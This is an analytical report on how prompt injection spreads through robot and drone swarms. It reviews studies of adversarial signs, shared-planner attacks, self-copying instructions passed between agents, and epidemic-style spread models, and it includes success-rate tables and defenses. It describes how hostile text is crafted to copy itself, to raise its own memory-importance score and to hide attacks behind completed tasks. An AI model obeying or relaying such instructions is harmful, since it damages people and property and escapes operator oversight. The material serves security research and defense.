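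A self-propagating instruction doesn't need a programming error to spread, so it could pass between robots from different manufacturers that have no code in common. The robots that follow it are deceived rather than captured, and an engineer who inspected their software would find nothing altered. The instruction is less dependable than a computer worm, though, because language models don't always comply with it.

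An attacker can capture a robot by deceiving it. In the conference talk *Skynet Starter Kit*, Qu, Xu and Xiao describe using prompt injection against the AI agent on a Unitree robot to gain full control of the machine.

### One device with many identities

A captured drone is only one of ten, so its influence is limited wherever the swarm averages or votes. In the earlier wind example, one false report of 26 metres per second raised the average from 6 to 8. But if drone 4 also invents ten more drones that all report 26, the average of the twenty reports rises to (9 × 6 + 11 × 26) / 20 = 17. This is a Sybil attack, in which one device claims many identities to gain more influence than it should have.

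An approved list of members, each with its own key, prevents most of this, because the invented drones have no keys on the list. In *Guaranteeing spoof-resilient multi-robot networks* (2017), Gil, Kumar and colleagues cite Douceur's finding that Sybil attacks are always possible in practical distributed networks without a central authority. They argue that keys are hard to manage when robots often join and leave, and propose instead to check where the radio signals come from.

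Ten invented drones all transmit from one place, unlike ten real ones. A signal bounces off walls and other objects, so it reaches the receiver from several directions at different strengths. Gil and colleagues call this pattern of directions and strengths a spatial fingerprint. Measuring it normally takes an array of antennas too bulky for a small drone. They instead move an ordinary Wi-Fi receiver a little, for example by spinning the robot in place, and combine the measurements. Software then compares the fingerprints and gives each identity a score, α, between 0 and 1. The score should be close to 0 for an identity that shares its fingerprint with another, and close to 1 for a genuine one.

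They tested this indoors with a quadrotor that listened to ground robots. Each run had either ten genuine robots, or nine genuine robots and an adversary that reported two to nine extra identities. The system treated any identity that scored below 0.5 as fake. It detected 96 per cent of the false identities when the adversary stood still or moved, and all of them when the adversary varied its transmission power. It wrongly flagged between 3 and 6 per cent of the genuine robots. A simpler method based on signal strength detected between 74 and 85 per cent of the false identities, and wrongly flagged as many as 27 per cent of the genuine robots.

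The method might do worse outdoors, because drones over an open hillside probably get fewer radio reflections than robots in a room. In a chamber that absorbs reflections, Gil and colleagues found that a genuine robot directly in line with the adversary looked fake, and that the system could distinguish the two only when they were about 3 degrees apart. *Lightweight Sybil-Resilient Multi-Robot Networks by Multipath Manipulation* (2019) argues that one antenna can't measure direction finely enough for reliable detection when conditions keep changing, and proposes fitting robots with tags that reflect the signal. *On the Impacts of Redundancy, Diversity, and Trust* (2020) points out that any guarantee from such methods is only probabilistic, because radio signals are noisy.

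One way to deal with the noise is to wait. In the system that Kaminsky, Vékássy and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Multi-Robot Collaboration With Uniform Exclusion Using Trust*, describe, each robot measures every sender's signal repeatedly and turns each measurement into a trust value between 0 and 1. From these values, it calculates a range that probably contains the sender's true average, μ. It ignores the sender's messages until the whole range is above one half. The range after k measurements, CS(k), satisfies

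P(μ is outside CS(k) for some k) ≤ γ

where γ is a risk of error that the designer chooses. The condition covers every k at once, so a robot can check as often as it likes without increasing the risk.

Kaminsky and colleagues tested the system on eight ground robots that had to agree on a heading. Five were honest. The other three were malicious and claimed two extra identities each, so the honest robots faced nine hostile identities. In 35 recorded trials with γ set to 0.05, the honest robots never trusted a hostile sender. They needed an average of about 40 measurements per link to recognize all the genuine senders. An earlier method, applied to the same recordings, accepted an average of 70 hostile messages per trial before it began excluding them, and every trial ended on a heading outside the range of the honest robots' starting headings.

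The delay is probably worth it for drones with language models, since a single hostile sentence could be enough to redirect one.

However, these radio checks test for repeated identities, not for lies. Gil and colleagues count every client that isn't a false identity as legitimate, even if it is malicious. The detector on Kaminsky and colleagues' ground robots compares the directions of different senders, so it can't catch a captured drone that uses only its own name. Their guarantee also assumes that the set of compromised links stays the same throughout the mission, so it wouldn't cover a drone that earned the swarm's trust and was then captured halfway through the search.

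### Deceived drones, and hostile text in the scene

An adversary might only need to put up a sign to deceive a drone, with no radio, key or access to the machine. If the model on drone 7 reads the sign and acts on it, the other drones can still verify that drone 7's key is valid, that it has only one identity and that its software is unaltered. But they can't tell from its report that a sign influenced its model.

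*From Prompt to Physical Actuation* (Nagaraja, Bahsi and da Cunha, 2026), a threat analysis of a single ground robot, identifies two problems on the wireless link between the robot and its server. An intruder could forge traffic, or the robot could send genuine data that includes hostile text from its surroundings. Message signing would stop only the forged traffic.

Early experiments on robots put malicious instructions in the operator's commands. Zhang, Kong and colleagues (2024), in *A Study on Prompt Injection Attack Against LLM-Integrated Mobile Robotic Systems*, tested this on one simulated robot run by GPT-4o. They then warned the model that commands might come from attackers and had it judge whether each input was an attack. This raised a combined measure of attack detection and performance by about 31 per cent.

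In *CHAI*, Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025) put the hostile text on a sign in the scene. The attacker can't touch the robot or interfere with its network, but knows its task and standing instructions and can query the model in advance. A program searches for a sign whose wording and appearance work across many views of a scene. The researchers then tested the signs on images the program had not used in its search.

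In one drone task, the model had to choose a roof for an emergency landing, and the attacker wanted it to pick a crowded roof over an empty one. In the other, a drone was looking for a police car, and the attacker wanted it to follow a different car. A third task used images to test driving. For a physical test, the team printed signs and showed them to a small robotic vehicle with an obstacle in front of it. The table gives the percentage of cases in which the model chose what the attacker wanted.

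| Task | GPT-4o, no sign | GPT-4o, with sign | InternVL2.5, no sign | InternVL2.5, with sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone landing, new images | 0 | 71 | 22 | 52 |
| Drone tracking, new images | 0 | 91 | 15 | 67 |
| Driving, new images | 2 | 82 | 33 | 51 |
| Real ground vehicle, sign on the obstacle | 4 | 88 | 17 | 54 |
| Real ground vehicle, sign to one side | 4 | 93 | 17 | 42 |

InternVL2.5 often produced the attacker's intended choice even without a sign, so the signs added less than its final figures suggest. The design of the signs also mattered. In the landing task on GPT-4o, signs in plain colours succeeded about 26 per cent of the time, compared with 73 per cent for fully designed signs on the same images. In one example from the physical test, GPT-4o's output noted a possible collision but still directed the vehicle forward because of the sign.

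These are high success rates, but both models are now old, and no real drone flew in the tests. Burbano and colleagues measured only what one robot's model decided, not whether the hostile text spread further. In a swarm, the drone's model might repeat the sign's message in a report to its teammates. Or the drone might send a picture of the sign to a shared planner, which could read the text even if the drone's own model had ignored it. In both cases, the drone's transmission would have a valid signature.

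The table below compares the three cases, assuming that the swarm has switched signing on.

| Case | Message authentication | A separate key for each drone | Radio check for repeated identities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spoofed drone | Excludes it unless the adversary has a key | A stolen private key lets it pose as only one drone | Can detect several identities on one device |
| Captured drone | Accepts its messages, true or false | Stops it from signing as another drone, and lets the operator expel it | Can detect extra identities, but not lies under its own name |
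| Deceived drone | Accepts its messages | Identifies the drone that sent the message, but not the source of the hostile text | Finds nothing wrong |

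## Spread through a shared planner

In a swarm with a shared planner, one model reads all the reports and writes all the orders. A hostile report that passes every check on its sender can therefore affect drones that never received it.

As before, F is the model, p is the task, and the two bars join pieces of text end to end. One step of the hillside search is then:

(a_1, a_2, ..., a_10) = F(p ‖ m ‖ d_1 ‖ d_2 ‖ ... ‖ d_10)

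Here, d_i is the latest report from drone i, a_i is the action the model assigns to that drone, and m is the notes the model has kept from earlier steps. Each action depends on every report by design, because the model needs the other nine reports to avoid sending drone 7 to a cell another drone is already searching.

### The kitchen experiments

Nagaraja and colleagues tested what happens when one of the reports is hostile. They attacked LLaMAR (Orozco, Nayak and colleagues, 2024), a planner for teams of simulated household robots. LLaMAR calls a language model several times per step. One call lists the remaining jobs. Another, the action call, uses all the robots' observations to choose each robot's next action. Other calls diagnose failures and check which jobs the robots have finished, though the version attacked did not include the diagnosis.

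Robots may complete more tasks when they share a planner. Orozco and colleagues report that LLaMAR completed 66 per cent of household tasks with two robots, compared with 25 per cent for a system that gave each robot its own model. The two systems differed in other ways too, so the shared context may not explain the whole gap.

Nagaraja and colleagues ran LLaMAR with GPT-4o-mini because the original model was no longer available. The robots had 30 steps to put bread, lettuce and a tomato in a fridge, while the hostile text was meant to make them break a mug and an egg. The attacker could see the kitchen and knew the robots' names, but didn't know how the prompt worked. A separate program that used no language model checked what the robots had actually done. The team did 252 runs, usually five for each condition.

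The first tests used a single robot and compared several styles of hostile text. When the text was among the robot's observations, the robot completed an average of 20 per cent of the hostile goal after a plain order and 70 per cent after a fake notice about the kitchen. After a fake override from a supervisor, it completed 50 per cent and put no food away in any run. A false warning about the fridge usually left the robot stuck, doing neither its own job nor the attacker's.

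Longer hostile tasks were harder to induce. For the three styles tested on both goals, the average success rate of attacks through observations fell from 63 per cent for breaking two objects to 15 per cent for a chain of four dependent actions. The simulator carried out nearly every hostile action the model chose, because the robots were allowed to do things like break a mug.

### Harmful work for a robot with clean observations

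Nagaraja and colleagues chose the fake notice for the team tests because a robot that obeyed it usually went back to work afterwards, which made any effect on its teammates easier to see. The prompt always listed the robots in the order Alice, Bob and Charlie. A teammate counted as affected if it took at least one hostile action during the run.

| Team | Robot whose observations contained the notice | Teammates affected | Runs that completed the kitchen task |
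|---|---|---|---|
| Alice and Bob | None | None | 2 of 5 |
| Alice and Bob | Alice | Bob in 100% of runs | 3 of 5 |
| Alice and Bob | Bob | Alice in 0% | 0 of 5 |
| Alice, Bob and Charlie | None | None | 2 of 5 |
| Alice, Bob and Charlie | Alice | Bob in 60%, Charlie in 60% | 2 of 5 |
| Alice, Bob and Charlie | Charlie | Alice in 0%, Bob in 0% | 4 of 5 |

In the two-robot team, Bob did most of the damage when the notice was in Alice's observations. Bob averaged 2.0 hostile actions per run, compared with 0.6 for Alice, and started earlier, at a median of step 6 rather than step 12. Alice averaged 23.6 actions towards the kitchen task, up from 16.6 without an attack. In effect, the model kept Alice on the kitchen task and assigned the breaking to Bob. The robots didn't need to exchange messages, because one model chose actions for both.

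Delegation would make an attack hard to trace. An operator who saw Bob smash an egg while Alice worked normally would probably switch Bob off, even though Bob's observations contained nothing hostile. To find the source of the attack, the operator would need a record of which input led to which action.

The operator might not notice the attack. In 13 of the 30 team runs with hostile text, the robots achieved the attacker's goal and also finished the kitchen task, so an operator who checked only the task would have counted the run as a success.

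When the notice was in Bob's observations, there was no delegation. Bob averaged 6.6 hostile actions and Alice took none. Alice did more of the kitchen work than usual but never finished it within the 30 steps.

### Why the order might matter

Nagaraja and colleagues attribute this one-way pattern to the order of the prompt. Alice's observations come first, so a notice there is already in the context when the model writes Bob's action. If the notice is in Bob's observations, they argue, the model has already written Alice's action before reading it. They conclude that hostile text spreads only to robots later in the prompt, and they recommend putting robots that handle untrusted text last.

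This explanation doesn't fit a design with a single action call. A language model receives the whole prompt before it writes the first word of its answer, so Bob's observations are already in the context when it writes Alice's action. The action prompt that Orozco and colleagues published makes the explanation even less likely, because it instructs the model to reason about all the robots' observations, update the shared memory and explain its plan before writing an action for Alice and then one for Bob.

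Bob took most of the hostile actions whichever robot's observations contained the notice. When both robots' observations contained it, Bob averaged 7.2 and Alice 2.4. These counts suggest that the model may instead tend to give the main job to the robot at the top of the list and any extra work to robots further down. This would also fit the results with three robots. The experiments can't settle the question because the order of the robots never changed. A useful test would be to list Bob's observations first while still asking for Alice's action first.

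Evidence from text-only systems also suggests that hostile text can spread backward as well as forward. To save money, some services put questions from several users into one model call, which is called batch prompting. In *Efficient but Vulnerable*, Yue and Yao (2025) added a hostile instruction to one randomly chosen question in each batch of five. The instruction was to change all the answers, for example by adding a link or altering the final number. Across 8,000 batches, GPT-4o-mini followed it in an average of 93.2 per cent of answers.

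That figure would be impossible if hostile text could affect only its own answer and later ones. An instruction in the first question could then reach all five answers, one in the second could reach four, and so on down to one, so the average would be at most (5 + 4 + 3 + 2 + 1) / 25 = 60 per cent. Yue and Yao found that the instruction worked best in the first question but also tended to work better in the last position than in the middle, so putting a robot last in the prompt is weak protection.

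Yue and Yao's hostile instructions applied to every answer, while the hostile text in the kitchen study was about breaking a mug, which takes only one robot. The kitchen results might therefore understate how far a hostile text could spread if it required action from every robot.

In *Where You Inject Matters*, Guo, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave software agents running on newer models the same hostile text in different places. GPT-5.4 followed it 2.6 times as often in a project's documentation as in its code or data files. Text at the end of a document was generally more effective than text at the start. The order in which the agent read its sources made little difference in 1,440 tests. The most effective locations varied from model to model, so a prompt order that protected one planner might stop working after the developer switched models.

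### A separate call for each robot

Nagaraja and colleagues also tried splitting the action call, so that the model chose each robot's action separately:

a_i = F(p ‖ m ‖ d_i)

The call for Bob now contained the task, the shared notes and list of jobs, and Bob's own observations, but not Alice's. When the notice was in Alice's observations, Bob acted harmfully in 0 per cent of runs, down from 60 per cent. In a team of three, neither Bob nor Charlie took a hostile action in any of the five runs.

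With separate calls, Alice's average number of hostile actions rose from 0.8 to 4.4 per run, because the call that contained the notice could no longer assign the breaking to Bob. The team still achieved 50 per cent of the hostile goal, down from 90 per cent. When both robots' observations contained the notice, Bob acted harmfully in every run, with or without separate calls. Separate calls can therefore limit the spread of an attack between robots, but they don't make any robot more resistant to it.

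The separation was also incomplete, because the call that listed the remaining jobs still read every robot's observations. In three of the five runs, it put hostile jobs on the list that Bob's action call received, but the model kept Bob on the original task. Shared memory was another, weaker route, through which a hostile text led Bob to take a harmful action in one of five runs.

Giving each robot its own memory might close that route, but the robots would then lose useful information from their teammates. Nagaraja and colleagues didn't test this. With a separate call for each drone, a ten-drone swarm would need ten action calls at each step instead of one, and each call would have less information about the other drones' actions. If the drones messaged each other to make up for this, those messages could carry hostile text.

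Keeping the single call and adding a warning would use less computation. Yue and Yao told models to treat each question in a batch independently. This cut the attack's success rate on GPT-4o-mini from 93.2 to 52.8 per cent, but hostile text designed to override the warning raised it to 84.9 per cent. The attacks succeeded far less often on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, at 0.7 per cent for the ordinary version and 1.7 per cent for the overriding one. But a shared planner can't treat its reports independently, because it has to coordinate the drones. It would need a subtler instruction, such as to use the facts in drone 4's report when directing drone 7 but ignore any orders in it.

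### What five runs can support

Nagaraja and colleagues twice tested a condition with two robots, a shared action call and the notice in Alice's observations. Bob acted harmfully in all five runs of the first test, but in only three of five when they repeated it for comparison with separate calls. They attributed the difference to chance, which is plausible. Bob acted harmfully in eight of the ten runs overall, and if the true rate were 80 per cent, a set of five would produce five harmful runs about 33 per cent of the time and exactly three about 20 per cent of the time.

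Five runs give only a rough estimate of how often harm occurs. The 95 per cent confidence interval is 48 to 100 per cent for five harmful runs out of five, 15 to 95 per cent for three out of five, and 0 to 52 per cent for none. The five-out-of-five result is good evidence that a hostile observation can often affect a teammate, but not that it always will.

The difference between attacking Alice and attacking Bob is stronger evidence than the drop from three runs to none with separate calls. If the target made no difference, a split of five out of five against none out of five would arise by chance less than 1 per cent of the time. A difference as large as the drop would arise by chance about one time in six. The drop is still easy to believe, because the call that chose Bob's actions no longer contained the notice.

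Some of the other comparisons are weak evidence. Nagaraja and colleagues suggest that each teammate is less likely to be affected in a larger team, because Bob's rate fell from 100 to 60 per cent when Charlie joined. But Bob's rate was also 60 per cent in the second set of runs with only two robots. The team of three completed the kitchen task more often with a notice in Charlie's observations than without one, but the difference, four successes in five runs against two in five, could easily be due to chance. One table also gives a rate of 50 per cent for conditions with five runs each, which is impossible.

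All the team tests used the same kitchen, task and model, so more runs would narrow the intervals but wouldn't show whether the results hold elsewhere.

### Applying this to ten drones

We can only infer how this would work in a drone swarm. Suppose one model directs the hillside search and reads a written report from each drone at every step. An adversary has captured drone 4 and adds a malicious instruction to its report. The planner might then send drone 7 away from the area while drone 4 keeps searching as usual. Message signing wouldn't help, because drone 7 would be following a genuine order from the planner. A check on commands could stop drone 7 from leaving the permitted zone, but probably not from flying to a cell that the swarm had already searched.

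It is safer to assume that hostile text in drone 4's report puts all nine other drones at risk, even though only drones 5 to 10 would be at risk if the text spread only forward. In Yue and Yao's tests, doubling the batch to ten questions barely changed the attack's success rate on GPT-4o-mini, which was 92.3 per cent. A planner may also keep old reports in its history, as the Web-of-Drones does. If the history comes before the new reports in the prompt, drone 4's hostile sentence will precede every drone's report at the next step.

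The rates in a swarm could be much lower than in the kitchen. GPT-4o-mini dates from 2024, and some newer models are harder to fool, though not consistently. In Guo and colleagues' tests of everyday office tasks, GPT-5.4 followed the hostile text only 2 to 6 per cent of the time, depending on its position in a document. In the coding tests, when the text was in a project's README file, the model followed one of seven harmful requests 86 per cent of the time and never followed four of the others. A planner's resistance may therefore depend heavily on what the attacker wants and where the text appears.

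The kitchen also had no radio links, so no report arrived late or incomplete. Nagaraja and colleagues inserted the notice's text directly into the robots' observations instead of having them read it through a camera. Because a real robot might misread a printed notice, they treat their success rates as an upper bound. This reasoning applies to signs in the scene, but a captured drone that sends written reports can put its text directly into the planner's context, much as the experimenters did.

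## Spread through messages between robots

A swarm with peer messaging has no shared planner, so hostile text has to travel from drone to drone. When drone 7 has just heard from drone 4, one step for the model on drone 7 is:

(a_7, r_7) = F(p ‖ o_7 ‖ r_4)

Here, o_7 is what drone 7 observes, r_4 is the report from drone 4, a_7 is drone 7's next action, and r_7 is the report it sends. Drone 2 then reads that report:

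(a_2, r_2) = F(p ‖ o_2 ‖ r_7)

Suppose an adversary has captured drone 4 and put a self-propagating instruction in its message, r_4. For the attack to spread through drone 7, its model has to accept the instruction, change the drone's plan, and write the instruction into r_7 in a form that the model on drone 2 will accept. The adversary wrote only the first message, so further spread depends on how faithfully the models copy the instruction. If each drone passes it on 80 per cent of the time, it gets through five drones in a row about 33 per cent of the time (0.8⁵).

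### The first measurements

Lee and Tiwari (2024), in *Prompt Infection*, tested this kind of chain among text-only agents. The first agent read an email, a PDF or a web page, and the others worked on the output in turn, as strategist, summarizer, editor and writer. The document contained hostile text intended to make the last agent give the user something harmful, such as a malicious link. One version of the text told each agent to copy it to the next. A simpler version only told the first agent to pass an order to the second.

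When agents saw only part of the message history, the simpler version had difficulty spreading past the second agent. The self-propagating version could spread further, although its success rate was about 20 per cent lower than when every agent saw the whole history. If one agent drops the text, the chain breaks unless later agents can read the original in the full history. A swarm in which every drone receives every report is more like the full-history setup.

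However, the simpler version, which did not copy itself, did slightly better at stealing data in longer lines of agents with a full history. That task required several agents to do different jobs, and Lee and Tiwari suggest that having to copy the text as well gave each agent more chances to fail.

Attacks failed more often against GPT-3.5 Turbo than against GPT-4o, the stronger model. When they failed, GPT-4o had usually ignored the hostile text, while GPT-3.5 had more often done nothing, made an error or copied the text incompletely. A stronger model may therefore be harder to deceive but more reliable at passing the instruction on once deceived.

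In a second experiment, a simulated town held between 10 and 50 agents, which talked in random pairs. The hostile text started with one agent and reached all of them by turn 4.7 in a town of 10, and by about turn 10.7 in a town of 50. Spreading to five times as many agents took little more than twice as long, because each newly infected agent began infecting others.

The spread depended heavily on memory. Each agent recalled three memories at a time, chosen partly by an importance score that the model assigned. The hostile text was written to raise its own score, which rose with GPT-4o from an average of 1.94 to the maximum of 10. When the text was not written this way, the infection died out after about three turns because the agents stopped recalling it.

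Lee and Tiwari also tried labelling each message with the name of the agent that wrote it. This lowered the attack's success rate by only 5 per cent, which fits Ye and colleagues' finding that labels have little effect on how a model treats text. Combining the label with an order never to modify the user's instructions cut the success rate to 3 per cent. However, the attacks were written by hand, and an automated search might have found better ones.

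### Newer models

GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 are now old, and later work has found mixed results for their successors. Two studies from 2026 used automated searches to find text that spreads among agents. Neither repeated the original experiment exactly, and both used text-only agents.

In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) began with teams of six coding agents. They gave one agent an ideology and a drive to spread it, and allowed it only to message its teammates. An ideology of AI supremacy spread among agents running DeepSeek V3.2, Qwen 3.5 or Gemini 3 Flash, but not among those running Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4 or Claude Haiku 4.5. Harmless ideologies, such as a devotion to whales, spread more easily.

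The experimenters then built longer chains of agents, which met in pairs and exchanged messages. They wiped the agents' conversations after each meeting, so an instruction could survive only in files that the agents had written. This time the instruction was to take an action, ranging from saving an advertisement to deleting a user's files. After a small drop at the second hop, the infection rate stayed roughly constant from one agent to the next. The search had favoured texts that included an instruction to copy them exactly, and this copying kept them from degrading.

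GPT-5.4, which had resisted the harmful ideology, was about as susceptible to these instructions as Claude Haiku 4.5. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was immune. Its first agent refused the instruction planted in its files, deleted it and warned the other agent. Resistance therefore varied with the model and the content, and a swarm's designers couldn't infer it from a model's general ability.

Where an agent stored the instruction also affected how often it spread. If the instruction was in a file that the agent's software always added to the context, the agent infected its next contact 55 per cent of the time. If it was in another file, the rate was 17 per cent, mostly because the agent never tried to pass it on. In a drone swarm, a malicious instruction may likewise be more dangerous in a drone's standing notes than in an old message log.

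Some messages changed as they spread. A call for one country's dominance became a lecture about computer infrastructure, but agents kept passing it on. An operator who searched for the original wording, or even the original idea, could miss an altered version.

Adding a short warning about self-spreading ideas to the agents' standing instructions made the agents almost immune, even when Papadopoulos and colleagues searched for texts that could overcome the warning. Some warned agents persuaded infected ones to remove the self-spreading instruction. The researchers conclude that the risk is real but currently limited.

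The warning might be harder to use in a drone swarm. If the operator's radio can't reach every drone, a genuine order to return may have to spread from drone to drone. A model that rejected every message containing an instruction to pass it on would reject genuine orders too. It would need another way to recognize genuine orders, such as the operator's signature on the original text.

*Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) reports wider spread on newer models. Each simulated user had a personal assistant, and the assistants never exchanged messages but only read and wrote files that their users shared. To spread, a hostile instruction in one file had to enter an assistant's memory, then a new file, and then another assistant's memory. The tests covered 36 simulated workplaces and households with 3 to 12 assistants each, all running the same model.

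| Model | Average share of assistants infected | Runs that reached at least four hops | Estimated chance of continuing at each hop |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 38% | 24% | 71% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 47% | 44% | 84% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 85% | 61% | 93% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 98% | 76% | 98% |

The last column corrects for runs that ended while the instruction was still spreading. In larger simulations with 30 assistants, the instruction reached between 60 and 100 per cent of them, depending on the model and the run.

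But these attacks used a service run by the attacker. Infected assistants sent it their new files, and it inserted a fresh copy of the full instruction. Without the service, the text degraded as the assistants summarized and paraphrased it. A drone in a remote area might have no internet connection to reach such a service, so the figures may overstate how far an instruction would spread in a swarm.

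The attacks were also expensive to develop. The search needed 4,002 test jobs to find a text that spread among assistants running GPT-5.6 Luna. A similar search against Grok 4.6 was stopped after 571 jobs because of cost, at which point about 20 per cent of attempts reached a second hop. *Share-Borne AI Virus* interprets this as a sign that attacks on stronger models cost more but remain possible. That is plausible, but the Grok search ended too early to show whether it would have succeeded. The paper also cites a September 2026 report in which OpenAI says self-copying injections emerged during adversarial training of its models, with no impact outside simulated tools.

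### From one robot to its teammates

Huang and colleagues studied this kind of spread among simulated ground robots. Each robot ran its own language model and could move, send messages and, in some tasks, use a camera or handle cargo. The attacker could speak to only one robot, called Robot 0, and deceived it without ever controlling its software.

The team tested the robots in three scenarios. In a warehouse, the robots had to patrol without leaving their assigned zones. In a hospital, they had to keep their cameras away from private areas. In the third, they had to stay in formation while escorting a robot carrying a hazardous load. Three models were tested in every scenario, and two more, GPT-4o and GPT-5.1, only in the warehouse. The table gives the warehouse results. Its second column comes from a separate test of how well Robot 0 resisted hostile requests.

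| Model | Prompt security, out of 100 | Obedience | Infectiousness | Stealthiness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 100.0 | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.68 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 65.3 | 0.66 | 0.90 | 0.83 |
| Kimi K2 | 77.1 | 0.69 | 0.52 | 0.66 |
| GPT-4o | 91.2 | 0.74 | 0.76 | 0.71 |
| GPT-5.1 | 100.0 | 0.77 | 0.62 | 0.70 |

Gemini 2.5 Flash had the highest infectiousness in the study, at 0.90. The highest obedience was 1.00, for Kimi K2 in the escort task, where the attack needed only 3.0 rounds on average.

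GPT-5.1 had a perfect prompt-security score but an infectiousness of 0.62. Huang and colleagues conclude that a robot's resistance to hostile prompts doesn't protect the team once hostile messages circulate inside it. The result supports this, but it also shows that a perfect score didn't establish that even the first robot, Robot 0, was safe. Robot 0 carried out 77 per cent of the hostile inputs it accepted during the attack. The security test used a standard set of hostile prompts, whereas the attack took place over several rounds and allowed retries.

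The team logged 832 unsafe events. Robot 0 triggered 320 of them directly, and the other 512, or 61.5 per cent, followed forwarded messages. In 368 events, or 44.2 per cent of the total, the message had travelled at least three hops, and in 86 it had travelled at least five. The paper's text describes the 44.2 per cent as a share of runs, but in its table the figure is a share of events. The two shares could differ because one run in which many robots misbehaved could contribute many events.

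In a successful attack on a large team, most events would be expected to follow forwarded messages, because the attacker speaks to only one robot. The 61.5 per cent figure is good evidence that robots acted on messages from other robots, but it doesn't measure the chance that any one message would succeed, because it leaves out the messages that robots ignored.

### What the scores measure

The stealthiness score is easy to misread. If the attacker sends A inputs to Robot 0 and the robots send each other M messages, the score is:

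S = M / (A + M)

The stealthiness score, S, measures how small the attacker's share of the traffic is. With 10 inputs from the attacker and 20 messages between robots, S is 0.67. It rises to 0.90 if the robots send 90 messages, even if the extra messages are all about a suspicious order from Robot 0. Nobody tried to detect the attack, so a stealthiness of 0.81 doesn't mean that 81 per cent of attacks would go unnoticed. An operator who monitored the robots' messages might find an attack easier to spot if it set off more of them, even though its score would be higher.

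Obedience and infectiousness aren't on the same scale either. Obedience is the share of accepted inputs that Robot 0 carried out, whereas infectiousness concerns the followers, which are all the other robots. Each follower i gets a score s_i, which rises the first time it commits each kind of violation:

C = average over followers of s_i / Z_i

Z_i is the most that follower i could score given its role, so a robot that can't access the cargo doesn't lower the average by not mishandling it. Violations that follow relayed messages count for more, so an infectiousness of 0.62 doesn't mean that 62 per cent of the followers misbehaved. Suppose, using made-up weights, that a violation counts for 0.5 if Robot 0 prompted it directly and 1 if a relayed message did. If all nine followers misbehave after hearing from Robot 0, the score is 0.50. If only five misbehave, but all after relayed messages,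 the score is higher, at 5/9 = 0.56, even though fewer robots were affected.

The obedience score leaves out every input that Robot 0 refused, but a follower that refuses everything lowers the infectiousness score. GPT-5.1's scores of 0.77 for obedience and 0.62 for infectiousness therefore can't show whether Robot 0 or its teammates were easier to influence.

### How much of the spread the robots chose

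Huang and colleagues describe infectiousness as a measure of autonomous spread, driven by the robots' own coordination after the attacker has influenced Robot 0. The spread in their published algorithm is less autonomous than this suggests, because the test procedure chooses which robot receives the hostile message next. If that robot doesn't adopt the message, the procedure can try again, up to a set limit. It also chooses which robot to push towards each unsafe action, again with retries.

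The robots' models still decided whether to accept a message and what to do about it, so the experiment is good evidence that a model will often act on a hostile message from a teammate. It is weaker evidence that robots on their own would send that message to the right teammate or keep trying after a refusal.

The procedure can also raise the hop counts, because after each success the newest robot to adopt the message becomes the source of the next relay, even where Robot 0 could have reached everyone directly. In a team of six, five successes in a row would put the last robot five hops from Robot 0. If Robot 0 sent all five messages itself, no robot would be more than one hop away. The 86 events at five or more hops therefore show that the message could survive that many relays, but not that it would naturally take such a route.

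A better test of spontaneous spread would let only the robots decide whom to message and when to retry. It would also log every hostile message a robot received and what the robot did with it. The share of those messages that led to a new infection would help predict spread in a larger team.

A follow-up study, *When Coordination Becomes a Threat* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), compared an outsider who can only talk to one robot with a more powerful attacker, an insider who controls a robot and can send messages as that robot. In a drone swarm, the insider would be someone who has captured a drone. They don't need to persuade the first robot of anything, and they know the format and style of an ordinary message.

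The study covered five simulated tasks, three models and three ways of organizing the robots. Hostile messages led to unsafe actions in all three arrangements. When the robots only talked to each other, the first robot endorsed as many as 96.7 per cent of the hostile claims. When a central model proposed a plan before the robots discussed it, up to 97.8 per cent of the attempted unsafe actions succeeded. When a central model revised its plan after hearing from the robots, the attack triggered up to 88.3 per cent of the possible violations. These are the highest figures for each arrangement and they measure different things, so they don't show which arrangement is safest.

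The team left out a fully central planner because the robots it directs don't exchange messages. The kitchen experiments suggest that the lack of messages doesn't make such a planner safe, since hostile text in one robot's observations led the planner to misdirect another robot.

### When an instruction keeps spreading

Whether an instruction takes over a swarm or dies out depends on how fast it spreads compared with how fast drones stop following it. Papadopoulos and colleagues estimate roughly that an instruction tends to spread exponentially when each agent meets more than 1/b others, where b is the probability that an infected agent passes the instruction on each time it meets another agent.

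A simple model from epidemiology adds recovery. Suppose each deceived drone exchanges reports with k neighbours at every step and has a chance b of deceiving each one that isn't already deceived. It also has a chance d of recovering at each step, for example because the hostile report drops out of its context or the operator resets its model. A recovered drone can be deceived again.

On average, a deceived drone stays deceived for 1/d steps. It therefore makes k/d contacts before it recovers, and deceives this many others:

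R = bk/d

The instruction keeps spreading if R is above 1 and dies out if R is below 1. If i is the share of drones that are currently deceived, the change in i at each step is approximately:

bki(1 − i) − di

The first term represents newly deceived drones. The factor (1 − i) is there because a drone can't newly deceive a neighbour that is already deceived. The second term represents drones that recover. The two balance when

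i = 1 − d/(bk) = 1 − 1/R

In the ten-drone search, suppose b = 0.05 and d = 0.2, so a deceived drone recovers after five steps on average. With six neighbours, R = 0.05 × 6 / 0.2 = 1.5, and the share of deceived drones levels off at about one third. With three neighbours, R is 0.75 and the instruction dies out. A third of the swarm could be enough to disrupt a vote, because agreement protocols tolerate only a limited number of faulty members.

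These values are only illustrations, and a model based on averages is rough for a group as small as ten, because one drone might happen to recover before it deceives another. When R is 1.5 and the instruction starts with a single deceived drone, it dies out early about 1/1.5 = 67 per cent of the time. In a finite swarm, the instruction will eventually die out even if R is above 1, because at some point all the deceived drones will happen to recover at around the same time, but that could take much longer than the mission.

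The model assumes that every drone can recover, but a captured drone doesn't. Drone 4 will keep sending the instruction for as long as the adversary controls it. If x is the share of the other nine drones that are deceived, the balance becomes:

(bk/9)(1 + 8x)(1 − x) = dx

The 1 stands for drone 4, which is always a source, and 8x is the number of deceived drones among the other eight that a given drone might hear from. The table compares the two cases for b = 0.05 and d = 0.2.

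| Neighbours per drone | R | Drones deceived out of ten, if all can recover | Drones deceived out of the other nine, if drone 4 stays captured |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.75 | 0 | 1.4 |
| 6 | 1.5 | 3.3 | 3.8 |
| 9 | 2.25 | 5.6 | 5.3 |

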